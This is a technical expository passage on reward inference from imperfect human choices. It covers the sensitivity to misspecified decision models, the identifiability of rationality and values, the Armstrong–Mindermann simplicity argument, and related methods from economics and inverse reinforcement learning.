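No model of human choice will ever be exact, so reward inference is useful only if it can usually tolerate small errors in the assumed decision function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error can make the inferred reward badly wrong, but they argue that this usually won't happen.

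*KL divergence* measures the error in the assumed decision function. It is the average of ln(true probability ÷ assumed probability) over the choices the person actually makes, and it is 0 when the true and assumed functions agree. For the tea drinker with β = 1, the divergence is 0.77 if an observer assumes β = 5.

The pessimistic theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the position of a lever. For any set of observations and any assumed decision function, there is a chooser who diverges arbitrarily little from the assumption, yet whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

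One of their examples works roughly as follows. A person sets a lever between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, represents whether she likes low or high settings. An observer sees her choose 0.9 and, assuming softmax, infers that θ is close to 1. But she has a quirk. If θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times as likely as a softmax chooser to pick a setting within a tiny interval around 0.9. If that interval is a trillionth of the lever's range, the quirk affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, yet an observer who knew about it would take the setting of 0.9 as overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001.

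Hong and colleagues point out that this chooser is contrived, since her quirk has to fall exactly on the action the observer happens to see. Their optimistic theorem excludes such cases by requiring *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, the logarithm of each choice's probability must curve downwards, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters change. Then

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

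so a better model of the chooser guarantees a smaller maximum error. They offer an intuitive version of the condition. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her should never make her switch to vanilla.

The strength of the guarantee depends on c. For a softmax choice between two options with β = 1, c is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option at the largest utility difference the observer considers possible. If that difference is 1, the factor 2/c is about 10. If it is 4.6, p is 0.99 and the factor is about 200.

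The theorem's consequences for particular biases are looser still. Hong and colleagues show that if the chooser discounts the future at a rate γ\* and the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ\*| ÷ ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

With five actions, a largest reward of 1, a true rate of 0.8 and an assumed rate of 0.9, the formula gives 50, compared with 0.77 for the observer who was wrong about β by a factor of five. The formula shows that the harm can't increase abruptly as the bias grows, but it is too loose to be used to estimate how large the harm will be.

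The experimental results are more encouraging than the formulas. On three small grids, where simulated choosers either underestimated the chance of slipping or were short-sighted, the error in the inferred reward grew no faster than the divergence. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad and the observer must infer the pad's location.

For a test with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the observer's assumption about the players in steps, from near-optimal play to the imitation, and its estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily. These were the most favourable conditions for improvement, because every step brought the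 whole assumption closer to how the players behaved. Correcting one bias while leaving others in place is not guaranteed to improve the estimate.

These findings are compatible with the large losses in Chan and colleagues' simulations. A strongly optimistic or short-sighted agent departs far from softmax, and the bound on the error grows with that departure, so a large error is possible.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are less reassured. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems seldom have, and don't show whether strong log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Skalse and Abate also reject squared error as a measure of the difference between reward functions. Doubling all the rewards produces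 a large error but changes no preference, while the error between two sets of very small rewards can be small even if they imply opposite preferences.

Their own measure removes the harmless differences between two reward functions, including scale, and then gives a distance from 0, when both rank all policies alike, to 1, when their preferences are exactly opposed. The distance is 0 for the observer who was wrong about the tea drinker's β and 0.5 for the reward model that swapped answers A and B. Skalse and Abate derive the exact conditions under which a wrong decision function keeps this distance below any chosen limit. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

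The two measures can give very different results when choices are split almost evenly. If a woman takes A rather than B 50.5 per cent of the time, a softmax observer with β = 1 infers that A is worth 0.02 more to her. If a small influence he has not modelled lowers the figure to 49.5 per cent, he infers that B is worth 0.02 more. The squared error is tiny, but the distance is 1. If she barely cares which she gets, the mistake does her almost no harm. But if her β is 0.001, the same percentages mean that A is worth 20 units more to her. An observer who doesn't know β cannot tell these cases apart, so he cannot conclude from a small squared error that the mistake is harmless.

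### Risk aversion and the choice of error model

Economists face the same problem when they estimate how much people dislike risk. A common formula for the utility of an amount of money x is

U(x) = x^(1 − r) ÷ (1 − r)

where r measures risk aversion. It is 0 for someone who cares only about the average payout, positive for someone who avoids risk and negative for someone who seeks it.

*Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk* (Drichoutis and Lusk, 2014) estimated r from the choices of 84 Greek students, after excluding 16 others who failed a comprehension check. Each student made 20 choices between a safer lottery paying €2 or €1.60 and a riskier one paying €3.85 or €0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose in steps from 10 to 100 per cent, and in half the choices all the prizes were five times as large.

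The researchers fitted several error models to the same choices. They also compared expected utility with *rank-dependent utility*, a theory in which people overweight or underweight probabilities.

| Error model | r under expected utility | r under rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax or probit noise | 0.68 | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| The same noise, scaled to the range of utilities at stake | 0.58 to 0.60 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
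| Probability proportional to a power of utility | 0.60 | −0.50 |

The error model hardly matters under expected utility, but under rank-dependent utility it determines whether the students appear to avoid risk, ignore it or seek it. The expected-utility models were generally worse at predicting the choices of students left out of the fitting, so an economist can't avoid the problem by using only those models.

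The students are still cautious in the model that estimates r at −0.50, because in that model they also give too little weight to middling probabilities. With a standard weighting formula, an even chance of €10 is worth about €3.90 to them, compared with about €1.40 in the softmax version, so both models describe people who avoid such a gamble, but for different reasons. Suppose an adviser treats misjudged probabilities as a mistake and wants to serve only the students' values. He should recommend the gamble over a certain €6 if r is −0.50, but a certain €2 over the gamble if r is 0.65.

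The softmax rule can also leave r ambiguous when the observer knows β and has unlimited data. Suppose someone with β = 5 chooses between €5 for sure and an even chance of €12 or €1. As r rises from zero, she takes the €5 more often, up to about 88 per cent of the time when r is near 1.4. At higher values of r, the utilities of all three amounts are closer together, so noise matters more and her choices move back towards 50–50. If she takes the €5 76 per cent of the time, r could therefore be about 0.7 or about 3. The gamble is worth €4.31 to her at the lower value and €1.41 at the higher.

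More choices between these two options can't resolve the ambiguity, but offering her a guaranteed €3 instead would help, since she would usually refuse it in the first case and accept it in the second. The observer can also change the error model. If he divides the difference in utility by the range of utilities at stake, as in the second row of the table, the two values of r no longer predict the same frequency.

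## Whether rationality can be inferred together with values

The observers described so far assumed something about how the chooser errs. It would be better to learn this from the choices too, as Evans and colleagues' program partly did when it estimated both temptation and taste from the same three lunches. But that program considered only a short list of explanations. An observer who starts with fewer assumptions can't determine from the choices alone both what the chooser values and how it errs.

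### Indifference and carelessness

Suppose Ann picks tea over coffee half the time. Under the softmax rule, she may value the two drinks equally, or her β may be zero, in which case she could love tea and still pick at random. A longer record of the same choices wouldn't show which is true, because their probabilities depend only on the product of β and utility. The same problem arises with sequences of choices. In the models that Rawat and Rust review, multiplying σ (the scale of the unseen influences, or 1/β) and every reward by ten leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

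The ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to rank Ann's options, but it matters when he compares her with someone else, for example to decide who should get the last teabag. Suppose Ann picks tea 73 per cent of the time and Ben 95 per cent. Ben may care three times as much about having tea, or he may care equally and choose more consistently, with a β three times Ann's.

The host can find out by adding something whose value he already knows. If tea costs 40p more than coffee and Ann now picks each half the time, tea is worth 40p more to her, and her β is ln(0.73/0.27) ÷ 0.4, or about 2.5 per pound. If she had been picking at random, the price would have made no difference. This method gives Ann's and Ben's preferences in pounds, but those preferences are comparable only if a pound is worth the same to both of them.

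### One behaviour, many planners

The price test still relies on softmax. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could infer without assuming any such rule. They assume the observer knows what the chooser would do in every situation, which is the best possible data. They model the chooser as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer has to find a pair for which p(R) matches the known behaviour.

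Far too many pairs qualify. Any reward function at all will do, if the planner ignores it and returns the observed behaviour regardless. Three simple pairs fit everything that a smoker does, including buying nicotine patches and then lighting a cigarette:

| Interpretation | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| She is perfectly rational | takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
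| She is perfectly contrary | takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| She has no preferences | does what she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

A program that accepted the first interpretation would offer her cigarettes. One that accepted the second would try to stop her doing anything she now does, and one that accepted the third would have no reason to do anything. Most people would say that she wants to quit but gives in to cravings, and this fourth pair fits her behaviour equally well.

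In the donut example, closing the café helped separate the explanations because each one came with a fixed way of planning. Here no experiment can help, because the observer already knows what the smoker would do in every experiment and all four pairs predict it correctly. Acting cautiously does not protect a program either. For any policy it follows, some reward function fits the smoker's behaviour and makes that policy fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

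### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The three odd pairs look contrived, so one might expect this preference to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not. They measure complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of the pair. Their argument has five steps:

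1. Any pair that fits already contains the behaviour, because a short extra instruction ("run the planner on the reward") produces it. Describing the behaviour therefore takes at most slightly more bits than describing the pair.
2. Each odd pair takes only slightly more bits than the behaviour. The rational one, for example, needs only "give 1 to whatever she does" and "take the highest".
3. So no pair that fits, including the right one, can be much simpler than the odd ones.
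4. The right pair is probably more complex, because it also specifies which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.
5. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the opposite turns any pair into a contrary one of about the same length. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a sensible set of values from its exact opposite.

Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit in an explanation halves its probability. If the right pair is 100 bits longer than a rival, the odds against it are about 10³⁰ to 1. No observation can change these odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

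### How well the premises hold up

The length of a program depends on the programming language. The right pair is the simplest in a language where the single symbol "0" stands for it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the operations in the proof, such as reversing a sign or finding the highest number, need only short programs. That seems fair, since a language built around the right answer assumes it. Human brains may be a little like such a language, if evolution has equipped people to describe one another in terms of goals and lapses. But then people know what the smoker wants partly because of how their brains work, not just from observing her behaviour.

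The phrase "about the same length" in step 5 may also leave a gap in the argument, because the proof allows the two lengths to differ by a constant. A difference of only 10 bits changes the prior odds by a factor of about 1,000, so simplicity might favour the right values over their opposite. It might equally favour the opposite, because an instruction to find the lowest number is as short as one to find the highest.

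Step 4 is a conjecture, and the arguments for it vary in strength. A weaker one is that the right pair must specify the exact size of every bias. In an experiment on *anchoring*, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is weaker because an observer who knows the whole behaviour already has these figures. A better argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Behaviour alone doesn't settle such questions, so the right pair must contain extra information. It is unclear how much, since choosing among 1,000 definitions of a mistake takes only 10 bits.

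The negative result holds even if step 4 is wrong. If the shortest description of a person's behaviour is a set of goals plus a flawed method of pursuing them, then the right pair of goals and method is about as short as the odd pairs. Simplicity no longer counts against the right pair, but we still can't use it to identify that pair.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. A measure that penalises slow programs seems to count against the perfectly rational smoker, because her planner has to recompute what she would do for every action it considers. But the pair with no preferences isn't slow in this way, and the other two can avoid the problem if the planner is allowed to read the program that computes the reward. Another proposal is to require the planner and reward to be equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could divide all situations into two groups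 and use a different odd pair in each.

An observer may do better by looking beyond behaviour. In one example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and must call or fold. Her opponent Bob can beat her only with one particular pair of cards, but he is playing very confidently. If she calls, she may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has those cards. If Alice were a program, the observer could tell which from the code. For a person, the observer would have to know what the signals in her brain mean, which is itself a hard problem.

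### How weak an assumption would do

People regularly infer one another's goals and often agree, although the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observing behaviour. These are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

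The experiments on human observers support the claim that people agree, at least in simple cases. Baker and colleagues' best model closely matched people's average ratings of the moving aliens, which it could not have done if those ratings had been arbitrary. But averages hide disagreement, as the rankings of electric shocks showed, and people who agree may all be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann use disagreement about rationality to defend step 4 and agreement about goals to argue for shared assumptions. These positions are compatible, because people can agree that a smoker who buys patches wants to quit and still disagree about a puzzle with gambles.

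One candidate assumption is that the chooser does fairly well by her own values. This rules out the contrary smoker, who does as badly as possible, but not the other two odd pairs, because a perfectly rational smoker makes no mistakes and a smoker with no preferences does equally well whatever she chooses. The observer also has to restrict what the chooser can value. For example, if rewards may depend on her health and money but not on the act of smoking itself, he can no longer give a reward of 1 to whatever she does.

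He could also believe her when she says she wants to quit. What she says is part of her behaviour, so the odd pairs account for it too. Believing her is therefore a further assumption, though most people would accept it.

### Learning biases from other tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two ways of adding information. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If an observer knows that she wanted to meet the deadlines for her earlier papers, he can learn from them that she underestimates how long writing takes. He can then allow for this when inferring what she wants in cases where he doesn't already know.

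Their choosers were simulated agents on grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A neural network represented the planner, with a map and a set of rewards as its input and behaviour as its output. The first method uses known rewards:

1. Train the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, until it reproduces the chooser's behaviour.
2. Keep the network fixed. For each of 1,000 other tasks, adjust the rewards until the network's output matches what the chooser did.

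The second method assumes that the chooser is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents, and the observer uses it to make a first estimate of the rewards. He then adjusts the network and the estimate together to fit the chooser's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tried 12 kinds of chooser. Six had no softmax noise: an optimal planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and two that misjudged the chance of slipping. The other six were the same choosers with softmax noise added. The table shows the reward an optimal planner would earn by relying on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns average the published figures for individual choosers.

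| Observer | Choosers without noise | Choosers with noise | All choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal chooser | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assumes a softmax chooser | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learns the planner, starting from near-optimality | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Assumes near-optimality, with an exact planner and no network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

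Starting from the assumption that the chooser is near-optimal worked about as well as whichever standard assumption suited the chooser. Its main benefit was therefore that the observer did not need to know whether the chooser was noisy. Using known rewards improved results further for noisy choosers, especially those also tempted by nearby rewards.

The impossibility result showed up in practice when Shah and colleagues skipped the initial training on optimal agents. The average score fell to 2.6 per cent, yet this version predicted behaviour on maps with new walls better than the version with the initial training. For optimal choosers, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 64 per cent. Its planner and reward together fitted the behaviour, but the reward was useless as a guide to what the chooser wanted.

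Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. With an optimal chooser, the exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the method with known rewards 86.9. But the exact planner's assumption of optimality was correct in that comparison, and with noisy choosers it did far worse than either learning method. The results are therefore evidence of the network's limits and give little support to assuming optimality.

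Both methods require the chooser to plan the same way on every task and the observer to know the map. The first also requires the observer to know the rewards on thousands of tasks, which would be hard to arrange when the chooser is a person.

### Calibrating β on known answers

Estimating a single number takes much less data. Ghosal and colleagues told the chooser what to aim for, recorded her responses, and found the β that made those responses most probable, using four known reward functions with five responses to each. For repeated choices from the same options, the best-fitting β is the one at which softmax predicts the average reward she earned. When simulated choosers followed softmax, an observer who calibrated β this way did about as well as one who knew the true value.

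An observer can overestimate β from 20 responses if the questions are easy. Someone who picks the better of two options 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 20 comparisons, and if they make none, the best-fitting β is infinite. Overestimating β is usually more harmful than underestimating it, and the observer can avoid it by using harder questions or a prior for β.

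Calibration also depends on how seriously the chooser takes the exercise. It measures β per point of a score someone else set. To apply that β to the chooser's own values, the observer must assume that a unit of her utility affects her choices as much as a point did. If she cares more about her lunch than about the points, she will choose more carefully at lunch, and the observer will mistake the extra care for stronger preferences.

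Ghosal and colleagues note that one could instead fit β to choices when the reward is unknown, by averaging over the possible rewards. The prior over rewards then has to fix the scale of utility.

### Several environments, and what economists fix in advance

Watching a chooser in several environments helps an observer infer her values and rationality together, if enough about her stays the same. Suppose a student can study tonight, at a cost of 1, for a result tomorrow that is worth B to her. She studies 73 per cent of the time, and the observer knows that her β is 1. With a discount factor of γ per day, this implies that γB − 1 is about 1. She may be patient (γ = 0.9) and value the result at 2.2, or impatient (γ = 0.5) and value it at 4. If the result instead takes two days to arrive, the patient student studies 69 per cent of the time and the impatient one 50 per cent. The observer can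 therefore use a second environment to tell impatience from lack of interest, as long as the cost, the result and β do not change.

But some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. Shah and colleagues point out that someone who minimises the opposite reward behaves exactly like someone who maximises the true one. The scale of utility also stays unknown if β is the same everywhere.

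Economists face these problems in models of *dynamic discrete choice*, where each choice affects the options that come later. Rawat and Rust describe identification as a challenge that these models share with inverse reinforcement learning, since many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Their formulas make it possible to work out what the observer has to supply. Let V be the value of being in a given state and π(a) the probability of choosing action a there. Softmax implies that

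Q(a) = V + σ ln π(a)

Because Q(a) is the immediate reward r(a) plus the discounted value of what follows,

r(a) = σ ln π(a) + V − γ × the expected V of the next state

The observer can learn from the record how often the chooser takes each action and what tends to follow. He can't read V from it, and he also needs to know σ and γ. Fixing σ only sets the unit of utility. If he knows γ and the reward for one action in every state (for example, that doing nothing is always worth 0), he can solve that action's equations for V, then use the other equations to find the remaining rewards. This works only if the unseen influences follow the assumed distribution and the chooser has accurate beliefs about what her actions lead to.

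Researchers often set the reward for doing nothing to zero by convention, without evidence. If that value is wrong, the inferred rewards still reproduce the recorded behaviour, but they may give wrong predictions when the environment changes. This is a risk for economists, who want to predict the effects of new policies. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers inferred Danish drivers' preferences from choices made under a very high tax on new cars, and concluded that lowering that tax and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off.

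Other uses depend less on such conventions. Google researchers inferred a route-preference function from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. An app that recommends routes needs to know how travellers weigh traffic against distance or scenery, but not whether they have strong preferences or choose carefully.

### Choosers who are still learning

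Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove guarantees for two kinds of chooser who are still learning. One is the *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero. An observer trying to find her best option can simply assume that it is her latest choice. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and her total shortfall over 100 evenings is 20, an observer who always recommends her previous choice has a total shortfall of at most 21.

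This guarantee requires almost no knowledge of the learner, but it only lets the observer copy her. The proof that he can't learn much more uses someone who makes the same choice every time. A user who watches a thriller every evening may like only thrillers or like all genres equally. Both fit the no-regret assumption. Whatever the observer estimates, he is wrong by some fixed amount in at least one of the two cases, and watching her for longer doesn't reduce the error.

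The other kind of learner follows softmax, using her current estimates of the utilities, which approach the true ones over time. The observer records the share p(a) of her choices that go to each option and calculates

estimated U(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all options)

which sets the average utility to zero. If she picks thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and westerns 10 per cent, then at β = 1 the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. At β = 2 they are half as large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks towards zero if her own estimates improve fast enough, though progress can be slow when she rarely picks some of the options. The observer has to know β, and it has to stay constant while she learns.

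Their table of results lists as an open question whether the observer can reliably identify a softmax learner's best option. But if every estimated utility is within 0.1 of the truth, the option with the highest estimate is at most 0.2 worse than the best. The result about utilities therefore already gives some guarantee, and the remaining question is whether the observer can achieve the faster rate they conjecture.

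### Keeping every compatible reward

An observer can also avoid choosing a decision function by keeping every reward function that is compatible with the behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, develop this approach for several imperfect choosers who share the same values. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who studied pedestrians and drivers.) The observer states in advance how far each chooser may fall short of the best possible result, and keeps a reward function only if

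best achievable reward − reward the chooser earns ≤ the chooser's limit

for every chooser. To make the limits meaningful, rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose one chooser takes option A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent, with a limit of 0.1. Another takes A 90 per cent of the time and B and C 5 per cent each, with a limit of 0.05.

| Candidate values of A, B and C | First chooser's shortfall | Second chooser's shortfall | Keep? |
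|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | no |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.025 | yes |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | no |
| 1/3 each | 0 | 0 | yes |

The first chooser does not settle whether A or B is better, but the second rules out the candidate that puts B ahead. Adding choosers can only shrink the set of candidates. Kim and colleagues prove that this set can come close to the set of rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if every chooser is poor, provided that the choosers fail in sufficiently different ways and each one's limit is close to its actual shortfall.

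They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated chooser knew about only one. As the number of choosers rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method that used β = 1 for everyone, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Every chooser had the same limit of 0.1, so rough limits were enough here. In another test, a small language model learned to judge solutions to arithmetic problems from five simulated demonstrators, who each knew how to use only one of five tools. After learning from all five demonstrators, the model preferred the correct solution to a slightly flawed one 75 per cent of the time.

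The limits affect which values the observer infers, much as β does. If the first chooser's limit were 0.4 and the second's 0.1, the observer would also keep the candidate on which only A has value, and would attribute the other choices to carelessness. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking how well the inferred rewards perform.

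The set also always contains the reward function that values everything equally, since no choice is a mistake under it. To get a more useful answer, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function in the set under which the choosers most outperform a policy known to be worse, such as random choice. But because the equal-value function is always included, the set is never empty. An observer who sets a limit too strictly and excludes the true values therefore still gets an answer, and cannot tell from the set alone that anything is wrong.
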